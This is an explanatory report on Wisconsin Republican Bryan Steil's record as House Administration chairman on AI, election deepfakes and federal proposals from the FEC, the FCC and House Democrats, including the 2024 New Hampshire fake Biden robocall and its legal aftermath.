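# Bryan Steil on AI, deepfakes and federal election rules

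## Who is Bryan Steil, and what could his committee do about AI in elections?

Bryan Steil is a Republican who represents southeastern Wisconsin in the US House of Representatives. Since January 2023 he has chaired the Committee on House Administration, which handles federal election law and the running of the House. During those years, cheap AI tools made it easy to fake a candidate's voice or face, and members of Congress and federal agencies proposed rules for using such fakes in campaigns. Several of those proposals fell within his committee's jurisdiction, but his authority over them was limited.

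Steil grew up in Janesville, earned a law degree at the University of Wisconsin and worked for a decade in the state's manufacturing industry, including as an attorney for a plastics company. NACo's *Hon. Bryan Steil*, a short biography from the National Association of Counties, describes that decade as teaching him how federal regulation holds back growth. This is a common Republican theme and isn't evidence of a view on AI. He won his House seat in 2018, succeeding former Speaker Paul Ryan. In his first term, he held a senior post on the commission that regulates the official mail members of Congress send to constituents. In his second, he was the ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party) of the committee's elections subcommittee.

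Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker, named him chairman of the full committee on 17 January 2023. In a statement that day, reproduced in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Steil* (2023), Steil said his priorities were an open, secure and accountable House and stronger public trust in elections. He did not mention AI, which is unsurprising given that ChatGPT had been public for only seven weeks.

Steil's chairmanship is nearly over. On 3 November 2026 he lost his seat to Mitchell Berman, a Democrat and emergency room nurse who was running for office for the first time, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Mitchell Berman wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Berman took 158,860 votes (51.9%) to Steil's 146,897 (48.0%). Steil had won by about ten points two years earlier. He conceded the same night, and the Wisconsin Elections Commission certified the state's results on 30 November, according to The Madison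 Focal's *Wisconsin Elections Commission Certifies November Results, Clearing Way for Spring Races* (2026). The Badger Project's *A Political Miracle* (2026) described the upset as part of a national Democratic wave. Within two days of the vote the party had clinched 247 of the 435 House seats, and it also won the Senate.

Nothing suggests that deepfakes played a part in the defeat. Irvine (2026), in *Berman declares victory over Steil*, described a campaign about health insurance, taxes and immigration. The issue closest to AI was a Democratic charge that a Republican budget law amounted to a tax break for data centers. Steil keeps the full powers of the chairmanship until his term ends at noon on 3 January 2027.

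### What a chairman controls

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. A bill to amend federal campaign finance law goes to House Administration. Its progress then depends largely on the chairman, who decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and whether to hold a markup, where members debate, amend and vote on the text. He has no deadline for doing either. Most bills in any Congress never reach a markup, and those still pending when the Congress ends lapse and have to be reintroduced.

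The chairman also invites most of the witnesses, though House rules entitle the minority to call some of its own. He picks the bill that the committee marks up, but any member may offer an amendment that is germane, which roughly means on the same subject as the bill. Joe Morelle of New York, the ranking member, and his fellow Democrats could therefore seek a vote on AI during the markup of a broad election bill, even if Steil never scheduled one of their AI bills.

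The other large power is investigation. A chairman can open an inquiry, ask companies and agencies for documents, summon officials to testify, and issue subpoenas if the committee has delegated that authority. On 20 September 2023, all six members of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law, appeared before Steil's committee for an oversight hearing.

In much of their written statement, the FEC's *Testimony Before the Committee on House Administration* (2023), the commissioners argued for more money, but they acknowledged in passing that House Administration does not appropriate funds; the appropriations committees do. Steil could question the FEC's decisions in public and try to change the law under which it made them, but he could not make the decisions himself.

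Steil also could not make a bill law on his own. Party leaders decide what reaches the House floor, the Senate has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. For Steil's first two years as chairman, Democrats held both the Senate and the White House. He had more power to block a bill than to enact one, but a majority of the House, normally 218 members, can pull a bill out of committee by signing a discharge petition. These petitions seldom succeed because they require members of the majority party to defy their own leaders.

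A chairman does not have to give a reason for leaving a bill unscheduled, which makes his inaction hard to interpret. He may oppose the bill, think it badly drafted, have other priorities, or know that the leadership would never bring it up. An unscheduled bill is therefore weak evidence of what Steil thought about deepfakes.

### Who regulates elections and campaign ads

States run elections in the United States, including those for Congress. They register voters, print ballots, and count and certify the results, mostly through county and local officials. The Constitution's Elections Clause (Article I, Section 4) leaves the "Times, Places and Manner" of congressional elections to state legislatures but allows Congress to "make or alter" those rules. A federal law passed under the clause overrides any conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Steil's Make Elections Great Again Act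 of 2026 would use this power.

Congress has regulated campaign money and advertising in federal races since the 1970s through the Federal Election Campaign Act, while states write the rules for races for governor, legislature and other state offices. The federal act already requires campaigns to say in many of their ads who paid for them, so a requirement to disclose AI content would extend a familiar type of rule.

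Congress created the FEC in 1974 to administer that act. It is a civil regulator; the Justice Department handles criminal cases. The president nominates its six commissioners and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Any policymaking or enforcement action needs at least four agreeing votes, according to *Federal Election Commission*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Garrett, 2023). On a full commission, neither party can write a rule or punish a campaign without at least one vote from outside its bloc. Supporters of the design, including Steil, see it as protection against partisan enforcement, while critics say it leads to deadlock.

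The threshold stays at four no matter how many seats are empty, and for much of Steil's chairmanship the commission had too few members to meet it. It has had fewer than four since 30 April 2025, when Allen Dickerson, a Republican, resigned. Another Republican left that October, according to the LobbyComply Blog, leaving two Democrats. Without a quorum, the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law (Garrett, 2025), though the law stays in force and staff continue routine work. When Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic group, sued the FEC for allegedly failing to act on a complaint, the commission's lawyers filed a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026).

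Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, counted a resulting backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties. On the morning of 7 December 2026, Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that the Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees that evening. Confirming both would bring the commission to four members, two from each party, and every decision would then have to be unanimous.

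For the first part of Steil's chairmanship, until April 2025, the FEC could have adopted a rule on deepfakes or ruled on a complaint about one. From then until the 2026 election it could do neither, whatever Steil or anyone else in the House wanted. Even a full commission works slowly, and the FEC's enforcement division shrank from 59 staff in 2012 to 36 in 2023, according to figures it gave the committee. A complaint about a fake video released in the last week of a campaign would almost certainly still be unresolved on election day.

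The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates political ads on television and radio, including cable and satellite services, but has no comparable rules for political ads on social media. Stations must identify who sponsored an ad and keep public files on the political time they sell. They may not censor an ad in which a legally qualified candidate appears on his or her own behalf, so a station that suspects such an ad contains a deepfake generally has to run it anyway. Stations have more freedom to reject ads from outside groups. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Steil's committee, oversees the FCC.

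The House Administration Committee oversees the Election Assistance Commission, which Congress set up in 2002 after the disputed presidential count in Florida. The commission distributes federal grants to states, publishes voluntary standards for voting machines and advises local officials. It can help a county clerk prepare for a faked recording that sends voters to the wrong polling place, but it cannot punish whoever made the recording.

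### Deepfakes and the possible responses

A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. A campaign that uses AI to draft emails or improve the lighting in its own footage has not made a deepfake. Neither has one that uses ordinary editing software to cut an opponent's real speech and reverse its meaning, though this may mislead voters just as much. A deepfake that is an obvious joke may deceive nobody. Much of the difficulty in drafting rules comes from the fact that AI-made material and deceptive material only partly overlap.

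Legislators have broadly three options, and support for one does not imply support for another.

A ban makes it unlawful to distribute certain deceptive content. Sponsors usually limit it to fakes of candidates, require proof that the distributor knew the material was false or meant to mislead, and exempt satire and news reporting. A ban goes furthest because a court may be able to order the material taken down. It is also the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false, and political speech receives the strongest protection.

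A label requirement, or AI disclosure rule, allows the content but requires the sponsor to state that an ad contains AI-generated material. Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules in campaigns than prohibitions. Campaigns with a reputation to protect will add the label, but anonymous accounts will not. If any use of AI requires a label, viewers will see it on harmless ads and may learn to ignore it. If only deceptive uses require one, someone has to judge what is deceptive, which is also part of the difficulty with a ban.

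The third course is to pass nothing new and rely on existing laws against fraud, defamation and impersonation, which apply whatever tool is used. Supporters argue that the wrong is the deception itself and that a law tied to one technology will soon be out of date. But a candidate who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a judgment would normally come long after the election. Someone can favour this course and still think deepfakes are harmful.

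### The ban on fraudulent misrepresentation

Federal campaign law already contains one provision that might cover deepfakes, though it doesn't refer to any technology. It bars candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves, or an organisation they control, as speaking, writing or otherwise acting for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to that candidate or party. A companion clause bars anyone from fraudulently posing as acting for a candidate or party to solicit money.

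Suppose candidate A's staff fabricate a recording in which candidate B admits to taking a bribe. If they send it from an account made to look like B's campaign, they have pretended to act for B, and the ban fits well. The case is harder if A runs the recording in an ad that ends with A's name and approval. Supporters of a broad reading argue that A has still spoken as B without B's authority, because viewers of a convincing fake believe B said the words. On the narrow reading, A has lied about B but has been open about who is speaking, and Congress banned only false claims to represent an opponent. The section's heading in the US Code, "Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", lends some support to the narrow reading.

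Under either reading, the main clause does not apply to a recording made by an independent political group or a private citizen, because it binds only candidates and the people who work for them. The fundraising clause would cover other people only if the fake asked for money. A general rule for deepfakes in federal campaigns would therefore need new legislation, which in the House would ordinarily start in Steil's committee. The FEC did not need Congress to decide whether A's signed ad breaks the existing law, but four commissioners had to agree.

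## What has Steil said about AI and deepfakes?

Steil has spoken about AI mainly as a tool for running Congress. His only known mention of an election deepfake was one sentence at a January 2024 hearing, and he did not follow it with a proposal for campaigns.

### The 2022 disinformation hearing

Steil's clearest statement on false political speech came before he was chairman and was not about AI. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Committee on House Administration's elections subcommittee held a hearing on how disinformation damages democracy. Steil was the subcommittee's ranking member because Democrats controlled the House. According to a committee press release, he doubted that Americans were "struggling to understand that not everything you read on the internet is true". He added that politicians sometimes lie and read out three favourite examples, all aimed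 at Democrats. One was Barack Obama's promise that people who liked their doctor could keep their doctor.

Steil said such statements were wrong but "don't demand government intervention. The government should not be the police of ..." He believed Americans could form their own opinions.

These remarks commit him to the view that voters, rather than officials, should judge whether a politician is telling the truth. That view counts against a ban on deceptive deepfakes, but much less against an AI disclosure rule, which leaves the judgment to voters and gives them more information. His examples were of politicians making false claims in their own voices, which a wary listener can discount. A deepfake is false evidence that somebody said something, and even a wary listener may be unable to check it. Steil was not considering deepfakes in 2022, so treating these remarks as his position on them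 would be a guess.

### AI inside the House

Steil's first work on AI as chairman concerned the House's own use of it. The House approved a paid version of ChatGPT for limited use in June 2023, and that August the Committee on House Administration began asking House offices and legislative agencies for monthly updates on their use of AI. The committee published its *Flash Report* (2023), the first in a series, on 14 September, six days before the FEC's commissioners testified to it. Steil and Morelle commissioned the report jointly with the leaders of the modernization subcommittee. By December, House staff were using AI to answer constituents' letters, draft memos and speeches, and summarise long documents, according to Government Executive's *How Congress is gearing up to take advantage of generative AI* (2024).

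In late January 2024, in the week of the New Hampshire presidential primary, Steil gave Fox News an interview about the committee's upcoming hearing on AI. He called the technology "a tool in a toolkit" that had made Congress more efficient and responsive, and said it brought both benefits and risks. He saw promise in using it to audit federal spending and to sort constituents' requests for help with federal agencies. The published interview includes no comments from him on deepfakes in elections.

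### The January 2024 hearing

The hearing, titled "Artificial Intelligence (AI): Innovations within the Legislative Branch", took place on 30 January 2024. Beforehand, Steil and Morelle said in a joint statement through the Committee on House Administration that they were working "in a bipartisan manner" on guidelines for Congress's use of AI. The witnesses came from the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and the office of the House's chief administrative officer, none of which regulates campaigns.

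Steil mentioned the deepfake near the start of his opening statement, which the Committee on House Administration published in full. He said new technology brings risks and rewards, and gave as an example of the risks that someone had used AI to "mimic President Biden's voice in a recent election robocall". He then said AI had also spurred important research and reduced government paperwork. He concluded that Congress had to be ready to manage AI's risks "while leaning into the rewards".

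The rest of the statement was about how Congress and its agencies use AI. Steil described experiments that helped visually impaired library patrons, made copyright records easier to use and summarised legislation. He wanted every legislative agency to have a comprehensive governance plan, meaning written rules on who may use AI, for what, and who answers for the results. He recommended the AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, for turning general principles into specific policies. Organisations that follow this voluntary guide assign responsibility for their AI systems, map where they use them and whom they could affect, measure the risks, and decide how to manage them. Steil also called for staff training, remarking that people who use AI could replace those who don't.

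The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Innovation within the Legislative Branch* features an exchange in which Steil asked how AI could help with old copyright registrations. The Library of Congress's chief information officer replied that it could make digitised records much faster to search. Steil did not propose a rule for elections.

Morelle spoke more forcefully about the robocall, calling it a "grave threat" and saying he had asked the attorney general to investigate, according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' *Ranking Member Morelle Opening Remarks at Hearing on AI* (2024). He didn't propose an election rule in his opening remarks either, though he did promote his bill to make deepfake pornography a federal crime. Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* described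 a hearing mostly about Congress's own uses of the technology. Given that agenda, the lack of an election proposal from Steil is weak evidence of what he wanted for campaigns.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The call that both men mentioned went out two days before the state's primary on 23 January 2024. An imitation of Joe Biden's voice used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told voters to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted arranging the calls. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) reported that Kramer had more than 9,500 calls made and that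 the caller ID showed a Democratic activist's home number.

When Steil spoke, nine days after the calls, the culprit was still publicly unknown and nobody could say how well existing law would work. Over the next two years, authorities and private plaintiffs tried several laws:

| Action | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices, early 2024 | Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Restrictions on calls with artificial voices cover AI-generated ones |
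| FCC penalty against Kramer, September 2024 | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine, which Kramer refused to pay |
| FCC case against Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls | Rules on verifying callers | $2 million proposed fine; $1 million settlement |
| New Hampshire prosecution, June 2025 | State laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all 22 counts |
| Federal civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters, late 2025 | Voting Rights Act, Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide ban on repeating the conduct |

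Neither FCC fine depended on the fake voice. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) penalised Kramer under a law against misleading caller ID, so he would have been just as liable if he had hired a human impressionist. FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel said the ruling on AI voices gave state officials the right to pursue those behind such calls and seek damages. But the ruling concerned telephone calls and would not cover the same recording on social media.

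In the criminal trial, Kramer's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in the primary. The jury acquitted Kramer. In the civil case, Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against him. The League of Women Voters called the judgment a critical precedent against the use of AI to deceive voters, but an uncontested judgment is a weak test of how the laws involved would fare in a contested case. First Amendment Watch's *Political Consultant Defies Court Order in Lawsuit Over AI Robocalls* reports that Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay the damages.

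The case gives some support for relying on existing law, since regulators and a court found grounds to act against the people responsible. But they acted long after the primary, and two of the most useful laws applied only because Kramer had used the telephone. Steil is not known to have publicly drawn either lesson from the case.

### The House AI policy

In September 2024 the committee and the House's chief administrative officer announced an AI policy for the whole House. It sets principles for responsible use and defines permissible uses, according to a progress report by the Committee on House Administration (2024). Any House employee can suggest a tool, and the policy lays out how officials should evaluate and rank suggestions. In the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024), Steil said the policy would make the House "more effective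 and innovative". Morelle also endorsed it, but described it as a foundation for safe use while Congress worked out the legal and ethical questions.

In December 2024, when the Committee on House Administration (2024) released its last AI report of that Congress, Steil spoke of gaining AI's benefits "while maintaining its risks", presumably meaning managing them. He was again talking about House operations. In January 2025 he took on a second AI role, as chairman of a Financial Services subcommittee on digital assets, financial technology and AI, which deals with finance rather than elections. In his office's announcement, *Steil Named Chairman of the Subcommittee on Digital Assets* (Office of Congressman Bryan Steil, 2025), he listed machine learning among the technologies creating an "exciting opportunity" for consumers and entrepreneurs.

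### The June 2026 hearing

On 25 June 2026 Steil's committee held a hearing on AI and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff within the Library of Congress. CRS writes the bill summaries on Congress's public website. Before the hearing, First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* explained that the twelve analysts assigned to this work could not keep up with the number of bills. Members had been urging CRS to try AI.

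Steil sounded more enthusiastic than in 2024. He said the world was in a "transformational moment", in prepared remarks that the Committee on House Administration published. He praised the office of Keith Self, a Texas Republican, for building a tool that summarises bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts regulatory impact statements for less than a dollar per analysis. He credited the committee's work over the previous three years with making such projects possible. He asked how CRS could "innovate boldly" while serving every member impartially and spending public money carefully.

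CRS director Karen Donfried reported that the agency had tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). She asked for $1.6 million a year for a more specialised, confidential model and five data scientists and AI developers. The technology improved so much during the two years of testing that the result is a poor guide to what the best models could do by June 2026. CRS planned further tests with ChatGPT, Claude and other products in the 2027 fiscal year.

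Steil asked Donfried how CRS was using AI while preserving its standards and its speed. She said the two could conflict. An analyst on a short deadline might give a member less than a full memo, she said, but whatever CRS delivered would be accurate. In another exchange that the Committee on House Administration published, she told Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, that she was not confident AI models could produce accurate analysis for members. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said the test results showed a need for guardrails. In his question, Steil treated accuracy as something for CRS to manage and did not suggest a wider rule.

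### Rules for Congress, silence on campaigns

Searches of the web and news coverage found no other statement by Steil on election deepfakes. He may have made one at the January 2024 hearing, whose official transcript, the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), runs to 104 pages. He could also have commented on social media or at a local event without reporters covering it.

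Steil has no known comment on two episodes involving AI deepfakes. By May 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had made deepfake videos of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, reciting comments they had written, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). The same article reported that Morelle was discussing his AI disclosure bill with the industry. In October, Derrick Van Orden, like Steil a Wisconsin Republican, drew a legal threat over AI deepfakes, according to Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026). The ten latest releases on the website of the Office of Congressman Bryan Steil at the end of October dealt with matters such as storm relief, Medicaid and housing, and none appeared to be about AI.

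Steil wanted Congress itself to have written rules, transparency, training and a way to vet new tools. He has not publicly asked for anything comparable for campaigns, though his committee is responsible for both subjects.

Setting rules for the House's own use of AI is different from regulating political speech. The House can tell its staff which software to use, as any employer can, and the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules without agreement from the other chamber or the president. An AI rule for campaigns would bind candidates and perhaps private citizens, and it would have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The House worries about leaked data and inaccurate summaries, while campaign rules would address attempts to deceive voters.

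Given this distinction, Steil could favour strict rules for House staff and none for political ads without contradicting himself. But someone who accepts the distinction could still support a label on AI-generated ads, since federal law already makes many advertisers say who paid. Steil has not given the distinction as his reason in any known statement on AI. The closest he came was his 2022 remark about policing speech, which was about politicians' ordinary lies.

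## How did he respond to FEC, FCC and Democratic proposals on AI in political ads?

Steil has no known public position on any of the main federal proposals to regulate AI in political ads. The FEC considered a rule on deepfakes for more than a year, the FCC proposed an AI disclosure rule for television and radio, and House Democrats introduced several bills that went to his committee. None of those bills appears to have received a hearing or a markup. He came closest to stating a view at a 2023 FEC hearing, where he talked about political speech in general.

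### The FEC hearing of September 2023

The six FEC commissioners testified before the Committee on House Administration on 20 September 2023, the agency's first appearance there in twelve years. The FEC was then taking public comments on whether to write a rule about deepfakes, but Steil's prepared remarks, published by the committee as *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2023), do not mention AI. He said every FEC decision should begin "with an examination of current law and the First Amendment". He also defended the commission's even split between the parties against a Democratic plan to cut it from six members to five, which he said would make it partisan. He noted that the FEC had closed 521 enforcement matters since January 2021, with an agreement rate of over 90%.

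Morelle thought that figure was misleading because it included so much routine business. He said FEC staff had recommended investigating illegal coordination between campaigns and outside groups in 59 cases, and the commissioners had authorised seven of those investigations, according to Roll Call's *Democrats rap FEC gridlock that Republicans say is a feature*. A complaint about a deepfake would probably also be a hard case.

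Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, was the member who brought up deepfakes. "Good Lord, who knows what this is going to look like in 20 years?" he asked, and told the commissioners it was up to them to be objective and keep elections free and fair. Murphy did not go as far as endorsing a rule, and this was his view rather than Steil's.

Steil's reported questions were about whether foreigners could give to a nonprofit that then funded a super PAC, and why the public could not easily download the donation records of ActBlue and WinRed, the parties' main online fundraising platforms. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Hearing with the Federal Election Commission* (2023), the majority's selection of exchanges, does not mention AI. Steil may have raised it in an exchange that neither account included.

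The FEC commissioners did little to prompt a response from Steil. In their joint testimony they mentioned the deepfake petition in one sentence, noting that comments were open until 16 October. *Written Testimony of Sean J. Cooksey* (2023) and *Written Testimony of Allen J. Dickerson* (2023) both discuss the First Amendment at length and do not mention AI. A week later the Senate Rules Committee held a hearing specifically on AI and elections, with witnesses including Trevor Potter, a Republican former FEC chairman, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *CLC’s Trevor Potter Testifies at Senate Hearing on AI in Elections*. Steil's committee is not known to have held a similar hearing.

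### The FEC petition

The petition came from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. An earlier version failed in June 2023, when the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines on whether to invite comments, according to Gersony's *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content* (2023). Republicans led by Dickerson wanted guidance from Congress first, and Dara Lindenbaum, the Democratic chair, was also "skeptical" of the FEC's authority even as she voted to proceed, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023). Public Citizen filed again in July, and on 10 August the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments.

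The group wanted the FEC to amend its regulation on fraudulent misrepresentation. The proposed wording would have barred candidates from using deliberately false AI content to misrepresent an opponent unless the ad clearly disclosed that AI had generated the content and that it did not show real events. For example, a candidate who ran a fabricated recording of an opponent admitting to a bribe would have had to include this disclosure as well as sign the ad.

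The FEC received more than 2,000 comments on the petition. Fifty-two members of Congress jointly urged it to apply the existing ban to AI-generated ads and to require disclaimers on them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The Republican National Committee opposed the petition. Steil has no known comment on it. He had sent the FEC two comments that year on whether campaign funds could pay for travel to Congressional Hispanic Caucus events, because that question touched on House rules.

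On 19 September 2024 the FEC declined to start a rulemaking and instead adopted an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads existing law. The vote was 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* from AAPC, the political consultants' trade association. In *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the FEC said the ban on such misrepresentation is "technology neutral". A campaign breaks it by fraudulently claiming to act for another candidate or party, whether it uses AI, a forged signature or an altered document. The interpretive rule creates no new duties and does not bind even the commission. In *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the notice closing the rulemaking petition, the commissioners said they would apply the law to particular technologies case by case.

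This settled that using AI is no defence, but not whether candidate A's signed ad is legal. Sean Cooksey, the Republican who by then chaired the FEC, thought it generally would be. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, he relied on how the commission had treated older kinds of fakery. It had proceeded against a Republican campaign in California that mailed an attack letter on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats and named the true sender only in very small print on the back flap of the envelope. But it had found no violation in a satirical Republican mailer that attributed false statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real source. Cooksey's test is whether voters know who is speaking to them, so A may broadcast the fake confession, however convincing it is, as long as A admits to being behind the ad. He regarded such a deepfake as closer to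 defamation, which is a matter for state courts.

Public Citizen disagreed. In *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, its co-president Robert Weissman argued that the commission's existing authority "applies exactly to deepfakes" and accused it of avoiding a simple request. The R Street Institute, a think tank, welcomed the rule's focus on prohibited conduct rather than the tools used. Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), Democrats who had worked on the rule with two Republican colleagues, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124* and hoped Congress would do more.

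Cooksey also argued that worries about AI in campaigns were still mostly theoretical, since few federal campaigns had used it and careful viewers could often spot the flaws. That was a fair reason for caution in 2024, but it is much weaker now. By May 2026, Axios was reporting that AI use in election ads had "exploded".

The outcome fit Steil's request a year earlier that the FEC start from current law and act with votes from both parties. He may well have approved, but he has no known comment on the decision. His request was also too general to show whether he shared Cooksey's reading of the law or Weissman's.

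### The FCC's disclosure proposal

In May 2024 Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's Democratic chair, proposed labeling AI content in political ads on television and radio, without banning it. According to the FCC's *Chairwoman Rosenworcel Unveils First Step in New AI Transparency Effort* (2024), the agency would consider requiring an on-air disclosure and a written one in the station's public political file. The requirement would cover candidate and issue ads on broadcast, cable and satellite.

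The plan left out online ads. Rosenworcel hoped that viewers used to disclosures on television would grow wary of digital ads without them, according to CyberScoop's *House Dem urges FCC to press ahead with disclosure rule*. But viewers could just as easily assume that an unlabelled online video is genuine.

Cooksey objected within two weeks in a letter published by the FEC (2024). He told Rosenworcel that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over disclaimers on political ads, and cited a 1988 appeals court decision that the Postal Service could not require its own disclaimers on mail soliciting political contributions. Rosenworcel had relied partly on the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, but Cooksey replied that the act only required the FCC to compile information for the FEC's use. He described mandatory labels as compelled speech, and warned that new rules weeks before a general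 election would confuse campaigns and make stations reluctant to carry political ads.

Ellen Weintraub, the FEC's Democratic vice chair, disagreed in a letter to Rosenworcel three days later, arguing that no single agency could cover the whole problem and that rules from both agencies could complement each other. Cooksey's letter also noted that the FEC was considering its own rule. In September he voted against writing one, saying the FEC lacked the authority. His two positions are legally compatible, since an agency can have exclusive control of disclaimers without the power to police deception. In practice, though, they left AI ads without a specific rule from either agency.

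Morelle backed the FCC's proposed rule in a letter of 16 September 2024, published by the Committee on House Administration Democrats (2024), writing that the public "deserves to know" whether AI has manipulated the ads it sees and hears. He cited a clip of a fake Martin Luther King Jr. endorsing a Republican candidate for Congress in Michigan. This was a poor example because the clip had appeared on TikTok, where the rule would not have applied. He made a better argument about money, citing forecasts that political advertising would exceed $12 billion that year and that more than 70% of it would go to broadcast television.

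Both Republican FCC commissioners opposed the proposal, and one of them, Brendan Carr, called starting the process so close to an election "a recipe for chaos". Carr became the agency's chairman in January 2025, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the rule.

Steil has no known comment on this proposal either. His committee does not oversee the FCC, so his silence means less than it does on the FEC. The best clue to his view is his statement at the 2023 hearing that his ACE Act would make federal agencies stick to "their actual missions" and bar them from limiting free speech. That suggests some sympathy with Cooksey's objection. But he said this eight months before the FCC proposal, the agencies he named were the Internal Revenue Service and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a label limits speech much less than a ban.

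### The bills sent to his committee

Commissioners from both parties had looked to Congress to act, and in the House the issue fell to Steil's committee. The bills it could have taken up include three from his second Congress as chairman.

Julie Johnson of Texas introduced H.R. 5272, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), on 10 September 2025. The bill would forbid anyone, including private citizens and outside groups, from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. Media would count as deceptive if a reasonable person would believe the candidate really said or did what it shows, or would get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the unaltered original.

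The bill exempts satire and parody, and would let news organisations show a deepfake if they made clear that it was false or of doubtful authenticity. It does not explicitly exempt a campaign that labels its ad, though a prominent label might mean that no reasonable viewer would be fooled.

Candidates would enforce the ban themselves, without going through the FEC, which no longer had a quorum. They could sue for damages and ask a court to stop distribution, a request that would take priority over other cases. But they would have to prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil suits.

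Morelle's disclosure bill is H.R. 9922, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026). He introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other Democrats, including Johnson. Unlike the FCC plan, it covers online ads as well as broadcast, print, mail and phone banks. According to PRIA's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, the bill would require a label on images, audio or video that AI had substantially generated or materially altered, but not for minor edits such as cropping. A radio ad would need a spoken statement of at least four seconds, and a video with sound would need both written and spoken statements. The FEC could fine violators up to $50,000 per communication. The FEC would have 90 days to write the detailed rules, which it could not do without a quorum.

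A week later Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Ads Act*, H.R. 9985 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would amend the law to say that fraudulent misrepresentation includes misrepresentation through AI-generated content, which is close to what Public Citizen had asked the FEC to do. Public Citizen endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Schiff had a companion bill in the Senate.

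Steil's inaction is more telling for Johnson's bill, which had been before the committee for nearly fifteen months by early December 2026, than for Morelle's and Khanna's, which arrived just before the August recess of an election year. The committee was also busy with other work. In June alone, it held a markup and Steil introduced bills on voter identification and on lawmakers' use of prediction markets, according to a list of its releases (Committee on House Administration, 2026). Chairmen of either party rarely spend committee time on the minority's bills, so his inaction shows that AI ads were a low priority for him, but not that he opposed the bills' contents.

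### How strong are the objections?

The jurisdiction objection does not apply to a bill, because Congress can expand the FEC's powers. Cooksey and Dickerson argued that the FEC could not act beyond the powers Congress had already given it. Cooksey cited the pending bills as evidence that the FEC did not yet have the power.

His free speech objection also applies to legislation, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content, so the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Cooksey expected a ban on deceptive AI ads to fail because less restrictive alternatives exist. He cited a passage in *Citizens United v. FEC* that describes disclosure as one such alternative. That 2010 Supreme Court decision freed corporations and unions to spend on elections. His argument is a good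 one against Johnson's ban, but it also unintentionally supports Morelle's label, which is a form of disclosure.

In his letter to the FCC, Morelle had quoted the same decision on voters' interest in being "fully informed" about who is speaking, along with a 2003 ruling that also upheld campaign disclosure. These precedents help him, but they mainly concern who is behind an ad. An AI label tells viewers how the pictures were made, and a sponsor could argue that the government is forcing it to cast doubt on its own message. A court could accept that argument, particularly if the label were required for harmless uses of AI.

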